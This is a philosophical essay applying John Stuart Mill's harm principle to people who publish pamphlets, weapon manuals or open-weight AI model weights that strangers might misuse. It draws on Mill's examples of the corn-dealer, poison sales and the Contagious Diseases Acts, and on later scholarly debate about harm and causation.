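# Mill's harm principle and publishing capabilities that others may misuse

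## What does the harm principle say, and why is publishing a hard case for it?

Under the harm principle, a society may force a competent adult to do something, or to stop doing it, only to prevent harm to other people. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the principle its classic statement in *On Liberty* (1859). It clearly allows the state to stop a man from beating someone up, but not from smashing his own furniture. Publishing is often harder to judge because the harm may depend on someone else's choice. A person who publishes a dangerous fact, a piece of code or an AI model may never hurt anyone directly, but someone else may choose to use it to do harm.

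### Mill's rule and its parts

Mill wrote that the only purpose for which society may rightfully use power over a member of a "civilised community, against his will, is to prevent harm to others". A person's own good, physical or moral, "is not a sufficient warrant". Other people may argue or plead with him, but they may not compel him or punish him for refusing. The rule covers adults of sound mind. Mill excluded children and, in a passage that many readers now object to, whole peoples whom he called barbarians and thought fit for despotism.

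Mill meant his rule to govern "the moral coercion of public opinion" as well as law, because he thought that a society that punishes through disapproval leaves its victims "fewer means of escape" than most governments do. He accepted that people may avoid someone they think badly of and warn their friends about him, but held that deliberately inflicting a penalty needs justification. So a profession that set out to ruin a researcher for publishing a paper would have to meet the same test as a ministry that banned it, while a colleague who merely declined to work with the researcher would not.

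The harm doesn't have to have happened already. Mill thought conduct became a matter for morality or law, rather than liberty, once there was "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", to an individual or to the public. He thought nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. Conduct that breaks no specific duty and hurts no identifiable person may still do society a "merely contingent" injury, which he thought society could bear for the sake of freedom. He never said how large a risk must be to count as definite. *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that a smaller risk should be enough when the threatened harm is greater. It is not obvious whether publishing creates a "definite" risk, because the chance that any one reader will misuse a text may be tiny, but there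 may be millions of readers.

According to the same entry, Mill is concerned with harm that the victim has not agreed to. A boxer whose nose is broken in a fair match has no grounds for complaint. That exception will rarely help a publisher, since the people harmed by the misuse of a publication usually haven't agreed to the risk.

Mill warned against supposing that because damage to others "can alone justify the interference of society", it always does. For example, someone who comes first in a competitive examination or succeeds in an overcrowded profession gains from other people's wasted effort. Society still gives the losers no claim to protection from this loss, because everyone does better when people pursue their aims undeterred by such consequences. It steps in only when the winner has used fraud, treachery or force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes Mill's position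 as holding that causing harm always gives society some reason to regulate, but that other reasons may outweigh it.

This is consistent with how Mill justified the principle. He based his whole argument on utility rather than abstract right, and he understood utility broadly, to include "the permanent interests of a man as a progressive being". The drawbacks of interfering therefore always count. A restriction on publishing must aim to prevent harm to others, and it must do enough good to justify the lost knowledge, lost freedom and official mistakes that come with it.

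### What counts as harm

Mill never defined "harm", although his principle depends on the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Limits of Law* finds only examples, stipulations and hints in his text. Later writers have offered two main accounts of harm, and the case of the disappointed competitor shows how they differ.

On the wider account, a person suffers harm when something badly affects their interests, such as their health or livelihood. The losing candidate has therefore been harmed, though society allows it. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* defends this as the right reading of Mill. On this reading, violating someone's right is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The textual evidence is fairly strong. Mill used the example of the competitor to show that harm does not always justify interference, and the example would be pointless if the loser had not been harmed.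 He also held that people who hurt others without violating any right may deserve punishment by opinion, though not by law, which makes sense only if such hurts count as harm.

The narrower account of harm also requires that someone be wronged. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher who developed a version of Mill's rule in the four volumes of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (1984–1988), defined harms as "states of set-back interest" that result from other people's wrongful acts or omissions. This definition excludes damage from justified or excused conduct. If a rival's better product ruins a shopkeeper, there is no harm in Feinberg's sense, because nobody has wronged the shopkeeper. Feinberg also wrote that only human beings can invade an interest, so an earthquake causes harm only in the ordinary meaning of the word.

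Each account of harm has a drawback. If any bad effect is a harm, nearly everything anyone does harms somebody, and the principle protects very little. Holtug (2002) makes this objection in *The harm principle* and argues that measuring harm by people's welfare does not yield a plausible principle either. Feinberg's account leaves more conduct free, but we must decide who acted wrongly before we can know whether anyone was harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the obvious suspicion that the wrong alone then determines which conduct may be restricted.

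The two accounts agree that the victim of a misused publication has been harmed. Someone maimed by a home-made bomb has suffered a setback to about as weighty an interest as there is, and the bomber has wronged them. The accounts differ in how they apply to the publisher of the bomb's design. Under the wider account, it is enough to ask how the publishing affected the victim. Under Feinberg's, one must also ask whose wrong set back the victim's interest. The bomber's certainly did, but Feinberg's definition alone does not settle whether the publisher shares in that wrong.

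The name "harm principle" also comes from Feinberg. Mill wrote only of "one very simple principle", and some scholars prefer to call it his liberty principle. Jacobson (2000), in *Mill on Liberty, Speech, and the Free Society*, traces the term to Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984), but Feinberg had already used it in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, a chapter of his earlier book *Social Philosophy*. Jacobson's main objection is that later writers credited Mill with a harm principle without adopting Feinberg's idea that to harm is to wrong, and so treated any harm as a reason to interfere.

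There are now several versions of the harm principle. The paper *Harm Principles* points out that many objections to "the" harm principle apply to only some of them. Feinberg would let the law forbid serious offence as well as harm. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz would sometimes let it protect people from themselves. These disagreements matter less for publishing than they might seem to, because harm to others is a ground for coercion in every version, and misuse threatens to harm others.

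### What a developer gives away with model weights

Most of what people publish is meant to be read, watched or heard. AI model weights are an exception. A modern AI model consists of a program and a very large file of numbers, the weights, which a long training process has adjusted until the program gives useful results. A person would learn almost nothing from reading the weights, but someone who loads them onto a suitable computer can use the model to write software, answer questions about chemistry, or work through a task of many steps.

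A company that keeps its model's weights private runs the model on its own machines, and customers send their requests there. The company can refuse a request, keep a record of it, or close the customer's account. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some of these models need specialised hardware, while others fit on a personal device. Hedlin adds that users can often remove the guardrails meant to stop a model from helping with hacking or a biological weapon, and that the developer has no "kill switch" after the download.

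A developer who releases a model for download can no longer supervise its use or recall it. The model runs on the user's machine, so the user can make requests without the developer seeing them, and the developer may never learn that the user exists. Taking down the original file doesn't remove the copies.

Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in cyber abilities by only four to seven months. Hedlin opposes a ban, but wants American developers to find ways to remove dangerous capabilities before release and to build guardrails that users cannot easily strip out. Whatever the merits of that policy, developers do have to make these decisions before release, because hardly anything they decide afterwards will affect the copies already out.

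### Three publishers

In this report, a publisher is anyone who makes information, code or model weights available to the public. Three imaginary publishers serve as examples for most of the argument.

A *pamphleteer* prints an opinion, such as that a city's landlords are robbing their tenants, and some readers may be angry enough to attack a landlord. A *manual-writer* prints instructions accurate enough for a patient reader to build a weapon. A *developer* releases the weights of a model that can carry out harmful tasks for whoever runs it, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in a hospital's computer network.

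Nobody is hurt in any of these cases unless a stranger chooses to act. That act is an intervening choice, meaning a free and informed act by a second person that comes between publication and the harm. The publisher has probably never met the stranger, has no power over him, and may be appalled by what he does. Other people will use the same publication well. A tenant who reads the pamphlet may join a campaign for a new housing law, an engineer may need the manual to make such weapons safe, and the hospital's staff can run the model to find the weak points first.

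Each publisher gives the stranger something different, though. The pamphlet gives him a grievance, and he needs no help with the rest. The manual gives him knowledge, but he still has to find the materials, build the device and avoid blowing himself up. The model can do part of the job for him, including parts he does not understand. Ranking the three publishers by how much each contributes would be premature without some reason to think that this is the right measure.

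Publishing something can contribute to another person's harmful act by instigating it or by facilitating it. Instigation is urging or prompting the person to do the act. Facilitation is giving the person the means or the knowledge to do it, with or without wanting it done. A rough test is to ask whether, without the publication, the stranger would have lacked the wish to do it or the ability. The pamphleteer, if he contributes to an attack at all, instigates it, while the manual-writer and the developer facilitate. One publication can easily do both. For example, a manual may open with a preface urging readers to use it, and a pamphlet may print a landlord's home address.

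Mill asked whether people should be free to "counsel or instigate" whatever others are free to do. He answered that they should, though he had doubts about people who profit from the advice. But he was discussing conduct such as gambling, where the harm falls on the person who takes the advice. Nobody is free to attack a landlord or break into a hospital's network, so his answer does not apply to the three publishers. On facilitation, he warned that almost any legitimate freedom could be described, "and fairly too, as increasing the facilities" for some crime. Locksmithing classes and good roads both make some crimes easier, and a society that banned everything that did so would permit very little.

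Publishing also has a claim to protection that most conduct lacks. Mill conceded that publishing an opinion concerns other people, but he still placed it inside the protected region of liberty, as "practically inseparable" from freedom of thought. Jacobson argues that this protection never depended on speech being harmless. The pamphleteer can plainly appeal to it, but since Mill was writing about opinions, it is less clear whether someone who publishes a set of instructions, or a file of numbers that no one reads, can do the same.

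Mill's statement of the principle also supports arguments both for and against a ban on publishing the manual or the weights. The purpose of a ban would be to prevent harm to others, which is the only purpose for which he allowed compulsion. But he also wrote that, to justify compulsion, the conduct to be deterred "must be calculated to produce evil to some one else", where "calculated" has its older sense of "likely", and the publisher's conduct produces evil only if someone else decides to do harm. When harm will come about only through a stranger's free choice, may society coerce the publisher who made that choice possible? If it sometimes may, what has to be true of the publisher, the publication and the risk?

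## What did Mill allow when words or goods help others do harm?

Mill discussed several people whose words or goods help someone else do wrong, among them a speaker outside a merchant's house, a shopkeeper who sells poison and the keeper of a gambling-house. He never discussed anyone who publishes dangerous instructions. He discussed these cases in different places and never drew a general rule from them. Cohen-Almagor (2017), in *JS Mill's Boundaries of Freedom of Expression*, counts only one paragraph and one footnote in *On Liberty* that set limits on free expression, and finds Mill's treatment disappointing. Mill covered the cases about goods in more detail than those about speech.

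### The corn-dealer and the crowd

In his best-known example, Mill thought the press should be free to circulate the opinion that corn-dealers (grain merchants) are "starvers of the poor", or that private property is robbery. But he thought society may punish someone who delivers the same opinion to "an excited mob assembled before the house of a corn-dealer", or who passes it round the mob on a placard. In those circumstances, expressing the opinion becomes "a positive instigation to some mischievous act".

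Mill's distinction must depend on the setting, and several things about the setting change at once. He can't have been distinguishing speech from print, since a placard and a newspaper may carry exactly the same words, and those words contain no instruction to act.

The newspaper's reader has time to hear the dealer's side and decide that the paper is wrong, while the crowd may act within a minute. According to Cohen-Almagor, the speech to the crowd loses its protection because the listeners have no chance to reflect before they do what the speaker is urging.

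The audience is also different, because the people outside the house are already angry and each can see that the others are too. Cohen-Almagor, following Feinberg, compares a mob to a single person whose passions are easy to manipulate. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* goes further and suggests that the rioters may not be responsible for what they do. The speaker would then be the proximate cause of the damage, meaning a cause close enough to the harm, with no intervening choice, to bear responsibility for it. That may be too generous to the rioters, whom most courts would convict. But a choice counts as intervening only if it is free and informed, and a choice made in a furious crowd is at least less free than one made calmly at home.

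The probability of harm also matters. Cohen-Almagor imagines the same remark made 400 miles from the dealer's house, or to ladies in a Windsor tea-room, where it would be most unlikely to lead to an attack. But probability can't be Mill's whole test. Jacobson points out that a newspaper campaign against corn-dealers might reasonably hope to change the law and ruin them all, and Mill would still allow it. This shows that Mill tolerated great harm from an opinion when it came through politics, but not what he would have said about a newspaper whose articles regularly led to merchants being beaten up.

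The speaker's purpose seems to matter least. Mill did not mention it in the passage. Cohen-Almagor argues that a declared wish to cause violence strengthens the case for punishment but is not essential to it, because shrewd politicians hide their aims. Cejudo (2020), in *J. S. Mill on Artistic Freedom and Censorship*, agrees that it is enough for the speaker to speak recklessly, knowing what the mob might do, even if he does not want it to sack the house.

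The pamphleteer who attacks the city's landlords in print is therefore safe, unless he hands out copies to an angry crowd on a landlord's doorstep. The writer of a bomb manual also seems safe, because his readers are scattered and calm and need days or weeks to build anything. But it would be strange if a bomb manual were acceptable because its readers are calm.

### Urging someone to kill a tyrant

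Mill's other remark on the limits of speech is a footnote about tyrannicide. In *John Stuart Mill's Passage on Pimps and the Limits on Free Speech*, Tunick (2022) explains that Mill was responding to the Government Press Prosecutions of 1858, which targeted a publisher for circulating the doctrine that killing a tyrant is lawful. Mill defended the press, arguing that people should have "the fullest liberty of professing and discussing" any doctrine as a matter of ethical conviction, however immoral others think it. He declined to say whether this doctrine was immoral, because the answer did not affect anyone's freedom to discuss it.

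Mill wrote that instigating a tyrant's killing "in a specific case" might be a proper subject of punishment, but only if "an overt act has followed" and someone can establish "at least a probable connexion" between the act and the instigation. So a book arguing that citizens may kill tyrants is discussion, but a letter urging a particular officer to shoot a particular ruler could be instigation, and the state could punish its writer if the officer then tried.

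Mill said only that such instigation "may be" a proper subject of punishment. Cohen-Almagor gives the example of Colonel von Stauffenberg, who tried to kill Hitler with a bomb in July 1944 and must have urged others to join him. Few people would want to punish him for urging them, and Mill's footnote doesn't require it.

Cejudo combines the footnote with the corn-dealer passage into a single account of instigation, which has four parts:

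1. Instigation is speech that can prompt others to harm third parties.
2. A harmful overt act must follow the speech, and there must be a probable connection between the two.
3. An observer can judge from the circumstances, before anything happens, whether such a connection is probable.
4. The speaker must be responsible, either because he deliberately sought the harm or because he was reckless.

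Nobody can know whether an overt act will follow until it has. A censor reading a manuscript can guess that it will lead to murder, but the condition requires more than a guess. Cejudo concludes that, under the footnote, society could only punish afterwards and never censor in advance. That would rule out every prior restraint, meaning an official ban or licence requirement imposed before publication. In the corn-dealer case, by contrast, a policeman can see the danger before any violence begins. Cejudo also cites Mill's view in *Principles of Political Economy* that the law's business is "to prevent wrongdoing, and not simply to patch up the consequences".

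Scholars disagree about how to reconcile the two passages. According to Cohen-Almagor, Kevin O'Rourke thinks Mill would punish incitement only if violence occurs. Cohen-Almagor thinks the speaker outside the house has already incited the mob, whatever it does next. The text seems to favour Cohen-Almagor here, because Mill made the speaker punishable for addressing the mob without mentioning any attack on the house. One way to reconcile the passages is to treat the overt act as evidence of instigation. The circumstances alone show that a man haranguing a mob is doing more than discussing an idea, but they usually don't show this about a man who prints a tract, so a later crime may be the only sign that the tract was an instigation. Mill did not say this, but it would explain why he demanded an overt act in only one of the passages.

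Mill also left unclear what counts as an overt act. Cohen-Almagor describes one group of plotters who give up because the tyrant has too many guards, and another who go ahead but are foiled. Mill gave no way to tell whether either group has done enough to make the instigator punishable. Cohen-Almagor's larger objection is that punishing an instigator only after the crime is too late to help the victim and can only deter the next instigator. This objection is even stronger when a publication could help someone kill thousands.

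Mill's footnote on punishing instigation does not cover the writer of a manual that explains how to build a bomb but urges nobody to build one. If the police found the manual on a bomber's desk with the relevant pages marked, they would have better evidence of a connection than they could hope to find between a pamphlet and a riot. But the writer would still have facilitated the bombing without instigating it. The nearest case in *On Liberty* is the sale of poison.

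### The sale of poisons

Mill used the sale of poisons to examine how far a government may restrict liberty to prevent crimes and accidents. He had no doubt that it may take precautions as well as punish. But he thought the power to prevent crime was "far more liable to be abused" than the power to punish it, because almost any legitimate freedom makes some crime easier. To punish, a government must show that somebody committed a crime, but it could restrict nearly any activity if it only had to show that somebody might commit one.

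Mill accepted some prevention. He thought anyone who sees a person "evidently preparing to commit a crime" may step in, and that a complete ban on poisons would be right if people used them only for murder. But people also want poisons for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would stop those uses too.

This test would justify banning very few products, because it depends on everything people do with a product. One murder, or even a hundred, would not justify a ban while honest buyers remained. Nor would the test justify banning the weapon manual if engineers really do need it to make such weapons safe. Mill did not say what should happen when the useful purposes are real but trivial and the possible harm is enormous, and he had little reason to consider this because poison kills only a few people at a time.

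Mill considered three regulations short of a ban. He accepted a compulsory label warning that the drug is dangerous, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that he has bought poison. Such a label protects the careless without burdening honest customers, but it does not stop a murderer.

Mill rejected a rule that every buyer of poison must have a doctor's certificate, because it would make poison "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to obtain for legitimate uses. He assumed that some of the people turned away would have good reasons for buying it.

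Mill favoured requiring sellers of poisons to keep a register. He borrowed from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham the idea of "preappointed evidence", which is that the law can require people to create evidence at the time of a transaction in case a dispute arises later, as it does when it requires signatures and witnesses for a contract. The seller would record the exact time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, and the quality and quantity sold. He would also ask what the poison was for and write down the answer. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a third person to be present.

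Mill expected this scheme to be "no material impediment to obtaining the article" but a considerable obstacle to misusing it "without detection". An honest customer would lose a few minutes. A murderer could still buy the poison, but he would leave a trail. The register therefore prevents crime mainly by making later punishment more likely. It would do little against a poisoner who gave a false name or did not mind being caught.

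Mill's objection to laws that make a product hard to get was that they infringe the buyer's liberty, not that they infringe the maker's or seller's. This is puzzling, because a ban stops both sides from doing what they want. Jacobson suggests that the seller mainly wants to make a profit, which he can still pursue under the regulations, if less efficiently, while the buyer may need the product itself to live as he chooses. Jacobson's example is someone who wants a handgun for self-defence. The liberty that matters is the liberty to have the gun, so a ban on buying one would not infringe it if there were some other way to get one.

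If publishing a manual is like selling poison, the freedom most at stake is that of its readers. A government would have to consider what honest readers would lose, and the publisher's inconvenience would count for much less. But Jacobson's explanation works better for shopkeepers than for publishers. A shopkeeper forbidden to sell arsenic can sell soap instead, but a scientist who wants to tell the world about a discovery for free cannot satisfy that wish by publishing something else.

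Mill treated public houses in a similar way. He would let the state allow only people of "known or vouched-for respectability" to sell drink for consumption on the premises, and regulate opening hours so that the police could keep watch. The state could withdraw a licence if fights kept breaking out through the keeper's "connivance or incapacity", or if criminals used the house to plan their crimes. He opposed reducing the number of public houses just to make drink harder to get, because that "exposes all to an inconvenience" on account of the few who would abuse the opportunity.

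The word "incapacity" means that a keeper who is merely bad at controlling his customers may lose his licence for what they do, even if he wishes them no harm and takes no part in it. This is the closest Mill came to requiring a supplier to take care. But the keeper is in the same room as his customers and can throw them out. Someone who releases model weights for download has no such control over the people who use them.

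### Pimps, gambling-houses and stolen goods

A shopkeeper who sells poison profits no more from a sale that leads to murder than from any other. Mill found it harder to decide about people who make their living by encouraging what society thinks wrong. He held that gambling and sex outside marriage must be tolerated because they concern only the people who take part, but he asked whether anyone should be free to be a pimp or to keep a gambling-house. He placed the question "on the exact boundary line between two principles" and argued both sides.

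The arguments for tolerating gambling-houses are that taking money for something otherwise permissible cannot make it criminal, that society has no business deciding that conduct is wrong when it concerns only the individual, and that one person should be as free to persuade as another is to dissuade. The argument against is that the state may at least treat the value of gambling as an open question, and so may want people to decide without pressure from advisers who have a financial interest in their choice. People could still gamble at home or in a club they had set up themselves, but public gambling-houses would be illegal. Mill admitted that such a ban never works and can only force the houses into "a certain degree of secrecy and mystery".

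Mill saw "considerable force" in the arguments for restriction, but he would not decide whether they were strong enough to justify "the moral anomaly of punishing the accessary" while the principal goes free. An accessory, as the word is now spelled, helps or encourages another person's wrong without committing it. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* questions whether Mill was giving his own opinion when he mentioned the anomaly or reporting an argument. The doubt seems slight, since the sentence is in the first person.

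It isn't obvious why profit should matter here, since being paid doesn't make a pimp's advice more harmful. Tunick argues that Mill was concerned with people's ability to make their own decisions, which an organised class of persuaders with money at stake may undermine. That would explain why Mill worried about pimps but not about sincere believers in free love who give the same advice for nothing. It would also mean that Mill was considering punishment for a reason other than harm to others, which his principle forbids, a tension Tunick accepts. Since Mill reached no verdict, the passage is weak evidence for any general rule about speech.

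Mill was troubled by the anomaly of punishing an accessory when the principal is free to act. That anomaly disappears when the principal is a criminal, since nobody is free to bomb a railway station and both the bomber and his accessory can be punished. Mill's point about profit still applies. He said that the interest of dealers in strong drink in promoting drunkenness was "a real evil", which justified restrictions and guarantees that would otherwise infringe liberty. It did not justify closing them down, because people who drank sensibly needed them. A man who sells break-in software to extortionists depends on their crimes for his income, while a company that releases a model's weights to attract programmers gains nothing when someone uses the model to break into a hospital's network. Mill's point is a reason to watch the man more closely than the company, even if the two programs are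 equally dangerous.

Mill was much less hesitant about people who buy stolen goods. In an 1868 letter to James Beal, which *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* quotes, he called for much greater efforts "to root out the receivers of stolen goods". Without receivers, he wrote, "a criminal class, as a class, could not exist". He wanted the law strengthened or more vigorously enforced, though he admitted he could not say how.

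A receiver of stolen goods pays the thief only after the thief has freely chosen to steal and has done so. Mill still wanted the law to act against receivers, because they make stealing worthwhile as a career. The letter is good evidence that he thought people other than the one who directly does the harm could also be answerable for it. His testimony to a Royal Commission on the Contagious Diseases Acts two years later bears on the same issue.

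The letter offers only limited guidance on publishers. A receiver deals with the thief in person and makes his money from theft, and his trade has no innocent customers whose interests might count against a ban. A typical publisher has never met the person who misuses the publication and earns nothing from the misuse. Mill's remarks support acting against someone who knowingly runs a business on other people's crimes much more strongly than they support acting against someone who makes the same thing available to everybody.

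### Is speech free by right or by policy?

We can't tell from these cases how Mill would have classified a manual, because scholars disagree about how he classified speech. Jacobson argues that Mill gave people an unqualified right to express any opinion. Riley (2005), in *J. S. Mill's doctrine of freedom of expression*, argues that Mill treated expression as social conduct, which society may regulate in principle but should usually leave alone.

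Jacobson reads Mill's right to free speech as having no exceptions, even in the corn-dealer case. On this reading, the man outside the dealer's house may be punished for stirring up a mob, which is an action, but he may publish the same opinion in the newspaper the next morning. The police may therefore arrest some people for what they say, but there is no opinion that the law may forbid everywhere.

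Mill thought trade affects other people and so comes under society's authority, but that governments nearly always do better to leave it free. Riley thinks Mill took the same attitude to speech, allowing exceptions where speakers would do others severe damage. Even then, regulation may never ban outright a type of expression that an individual can consume without direct and immediate harm to others. Only extraordinary types of expression, those that necessarily harm others, are open to censorship.

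Both scholars can cite the sentence in which Mill wrote that the liberty of publishing opinions "may seem to fall under a different principle" from liberty of thought, but is almost as important and practically inseparable from it. Riley takes him to mean that society has the authority to control expression but should almost never use it. Jacobson objects that Mill called free expression almost as important as free thought, not almost as free from exceptions. Miller (2020), in *Place of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion in On Liberty*, also disagrees with Riley. By Tunick's summary, Miller holds that Mill allowed rules about the time, place and manner of speech, but no censorship.

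Jacobson seems to have the stronger argument about opinions. Mill said that free trade rests on different grounds from the principle of individual liberty, so trade is an awkward model for freedom of opinion, which he placed at the centre of that principle. Tunick fairly objects that pimps mostly talk, so a strict line between speech and action does not explain why Mill was tempted to punish them, though Mill left their case undecided.

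Instructions are harder to place on either reading. Jacobson's Mill protects "any factual or normative opinion", which would seem to cover a bomb manual, since a statement that two chemicals explode when mixed is factual. But Jacobson's reason for the protection is that people need open discussion to develop their judgement and character, and a table of quantities and temperatures adds little to that. Riley's Mill could regulate the manual if this did more good than harm, but he could not ban it outright, because anyone can read it without directly hurting anybody. The two readings may therefore disagree less about a ban than about milder measures, such as requiring a bookseller to keep a list of buyers. Riley's Mill could accept the list if it worked, while Jacobson's could accept it only if the manual were more like a drug than an opinion.

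### Persuasion and means

In the corn-dealer case, the speaker's words may make the crowd want to attack the house, but everyone there already knows how. In the poison case, the murderer has already decided to kill before he enters the shop, and the shopkeeper sells him the means he lacks. Do published instructions resemble the speech or the poison?

Mill could leave the press alone in the corn-dealer case because a reader with time to think can reject a bad opinion, especially if someone is free to answer it. With a weapon manual, more time helps a malicious reader build a better weapon by studying the text slowly and checking it against other books. Like the poison, the manual is dangerous because of what it enables people to do, and further discussion may make it more dangerous by correcting its mistakes.

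In other respects a manual remains like the newspaper. Unlike poison, it isn't used up when someone uses it, and readers can copy it and still have the original. A shopkeeper can record who buys poison, but no seller is there to record who reads a web page. Instructions also explain things. A bomber can learn from a passage which mixture is unstable, and a factory manager can learn from the same passage what to keep apart. A law against printing it would keep both of them ignorant.

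Model weights resemble the newspaper less than the manual does, since people download them to use rather than to read. If Mill's treatment of poison is the right guide, the developer may release the weights as long as they have real uses besides crime, subject to precautions that put little burden on honest users.

But the comparison with poison also shows a difficulty in Mill's principle. The register places a legal duty on a shopkeeper who has poisoned nobody, in case a customer poisons someone. Mill thought this was legitimate, yet he also wrote that the conduct society deters must itself be likely to harm someone else, and selling a bottle of poison to an honest customer is unlikely to do that.

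## Does the principle reach people who do not cause the harm themselves?

Mill would let the state require shopkeepers to record their poison sales, even if they have hurt nobody. This raises the question of whether the harm principle limits whom society may coerce or only the reasons for which it may coerce them. The harm-causation reading of Mill allows society to coerce only people whose own conduct causes or risks harm. The harm-prevention reading allows it to coerce anyone if doing so prevents harm, whoever causes it. The choice between these readings could decide whether the manual-writer and the developer are answerable at all for what strangers do.

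### Brown's rule and Lyons's reply

The philosopher D. G. Brown proposed the harm-causation reading in 1972. Tunick (2023), in *J.S. Mill's Puzzling Position on Prostitution and his Harm Principle*, explains Brown's worry that if "to prevent harm" is taken literally, the state could punish someone who had put nobody at risk in order to deter someone else. Suppose a government fears dangerous AI models and prosecutes a developer whose model can only sort holiday photographs, because the trial will frighten other developers. Even if this prevented harm, Brown's rule would forbid it, because under that rule society has a reason to interfere with someone's liberty if, and only if, that person's conduct is harmful to others. Lyons (1979), in *Liberty and Harm to Others*, notes that Brown meant to cover dangerous conduct too, so the police need not wait for a drunk driver to hit someone.

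Soon after stating his principle, however, Mill listed several things that society may force people to do for others, such as giving evidence in court, bearing a fair share of the common defence and saving a life. These examples are awkward for Brown, because a witness who refuses to testify about a robbery didn't commit it, and a man who walks past a drowning swimmer didn't push him in.

Lyons based his reply on this list. Mill would let society compel these acts, even though people who fail to perform them do not cause harm. So Mill can't have meant that society may coerce only people who cause harm. Lyons thought the compulsion is justified because it prevents harm. Courts need testimony to stop criminals from offending again, and taxes may be the only way to prevent starvation. Lyons suggested that Mill's principle might even allow a state to make people contribute to foreign aid to prevent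 a war.

Mill explained this differently, saying that a person may cause evil "not only by his actions but by his inaction". If that is right, the man who ignores the swimmer has behaved harmfully and Brown's rule already covers him. But Jacobson reports that neither Brown nor Lyons thought this explained all of Mill's examples, so even Brown did not think the harm-causation reading made Mill consistent. Brown concluded that we have enforceable duties to help people that go beyond not harming them, and that a more permissive principle would have to replace Mill's.

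Still, Mill's list is not enough to prove Lyons's claim. Mill added that making someone answerable for doing evil is "the rule", while making him answerable for not preventing it is "comparatively speaking, the exception". An exceptional duty to save a drowning man does not show that society may coerce anybody whenever that would be useful. Mill also said the acts on his list were for other people's benefit, and according to Jacobson, even Lyons admits that many of the joint undertakings are hard to describe as preventing harm.

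Jacobson thinks both solutions would ruin Mill's defence of free speech. Opinions can do harm, so Lyons's principle would let a government restrict any opinion if the restriction prevented harm, however indirectly. Jacobson argues instead that using power over people does not always infringe their liberty. A court summons may make someone miss a game of poker without outlawing poker. For Jacobson, a law infringes liberty when it forbids a type of action that people need to develop their own character and way of life. A court could then order the manual-writer to testify about a customer without infringing the writer's liberty. A ban on manuals would be harder to defend because it would forbid a type of action, though perhaps not one that anybody needs to develop their character and way of life.

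### Mill on the Contagious Diseases Acts

Tunick defends Brown's side with evidence that was not central to the earlier dispute. In the 1860s Parliament passed the Contagious Diseases Acts to reduce venereal disease among soldiers and sailors. Waldron (2007), in *Mill on Liberty and on the Contagious Diseases Acts*, explains that the health of the armed forces, which had roughly 270,000 members, was then a matter of great concern. In certain garrison and port towns, the police could take a woman they suspected of prostitution before a magistrate. She then had to submit to medical examination or face imprisonment, and the authorities could detain her in hospital if she was infected. Mill opposed the Acts in evidence to a Royal Commission in May 1871.

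Waldron finds Mill's opposition to the Acts "bewildering". The Acts were supposed to reduce the spread of disease from clients to their wives and unborn children, who had never agreed to the risk. If preventing harm is enough to justify coercion, Mill had a reason to support the Acts.

The commissioners put a similar point to Mill. He replied that a prostitute can infect only a man who "knowingly places himself in the way of it". Only that man can then infect his wife, he argued, so a government that wants to protect the innocent should direct its measures at the man. He proposed that a husband who infected his wife should pay her heavy damages, and that she should be entitled to a divorce.

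Tunick takes this reply to show that Mill's principle applies only to the proximate cause of a harm, and not to everyone whose conduct was needed for it to happen. In Tunick's example, someone fires a gun at a man and misses, and the man runs in panic into the path of a truck. If the driver could not have stopped, the shooter is responsible for the injury. If the driver could easily have stopped but hit the man on purpose, the driver is responsible instead. Tunick adds that the victim must not have consented. The principle therefore does not apply to the prostitute, because her client accepted the risk to himself, and his later conduct comes between what she did and the harm to his wife.

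The comparison with publishing favours the publisher in one way. A client who infects his wife without knowing that he is ill has chosen only to run a risk, whereas a man who builds a bomb from a manual chooses the harm itself. If the client's choice is enough to protect the prostitute, the bomber's should be more than enough to protect the manual's writer.

Tunick draws a similar conclusion about authors. If someone publishes a tract for the general public and a reader commits a crime, the author is not responsible, because the reader acted voluntarily. The speaker outside the corn-dealer's house is responsible, because a frenzied mob does not act voluntarily. Tunick concedes that a supporter of the harm-prevention reading could explain the same results by saying that society has the authority to punish authors but should rarely use it, because the threat would silence many useful writers.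 He rejects this explanation because Mill did not argue that way about instigation. Mill instead required a "probable connexion" between the words and the crime.

A probable connection need not be a proximate cause. If a letter persuades an officer to shoot a tyrant, the letter is very probably connected to the shooting, but the officer still acts freely. Mill thought the state might punish the letter's writer. So the reader's freedom can't be what protects someone who writes a general tract. The more likely reason is that we can rarely show that a general tract led to a particular crime.

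Tunick also relies on Mill's requirement that the conduct be "calculated" to produce evil, and takes it to mean that the person must intend harm. But "calculated" could also have its older meaning of "likely", in which case the requirement doesn't concern intention. Jacobson calls the word ambiguous and puts little weight on it. Requiring intention would also be hard to reconcile with Mill's example of the drunken policeman, who deserves punishment even though he wishes nobody harm.

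Tunick answers Lyons's examples by trying to show that the people in them do cause harm directly. A witness who refuses to testify may help to free a dangerous man, whose victims then suffer anxiety and lose their chance of justice. A tax evader leaves everyone else with an unfair share of the bill. Tunick finds the bystander at a drowning the hardest case, but suggests that Mill might have thought people have a right to the help that decent neighbours normally give.

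These explanations would weaken the protection that Tunick wants to give authors. If a witness directly harms people by leaving them afraid of what a criminal may do next, a publisher could do the same. Residents of a city might reasonably be frightened to learn that anyone can download a model that disables hospital networks, and the release would cause that fear without anyone choosing to misuse the model. Tunick could answer that the fear is too slight to count as harm, or that nobody has a right to be free of it. The dispute would then be about what counts as harm, and the test of proximate cause would do little to settle it.

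### Would Mill have spared the women?

In *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, Ben Saunders challenges Tunick's account of the evidence. If Mill thought that only the proximate cause of a harm was liable to coercion, he should have said that the state may not examine prostitutes at all. Instead, he said that it should not single them out. It should examine the men as well, or even the men alone, "but if the one is, certainly I should say both". Tunick suggested to Saunders that Mill may have been correcting a slip of the tongue when he first said this, but that is hard to believe because Mill made the same point twice.

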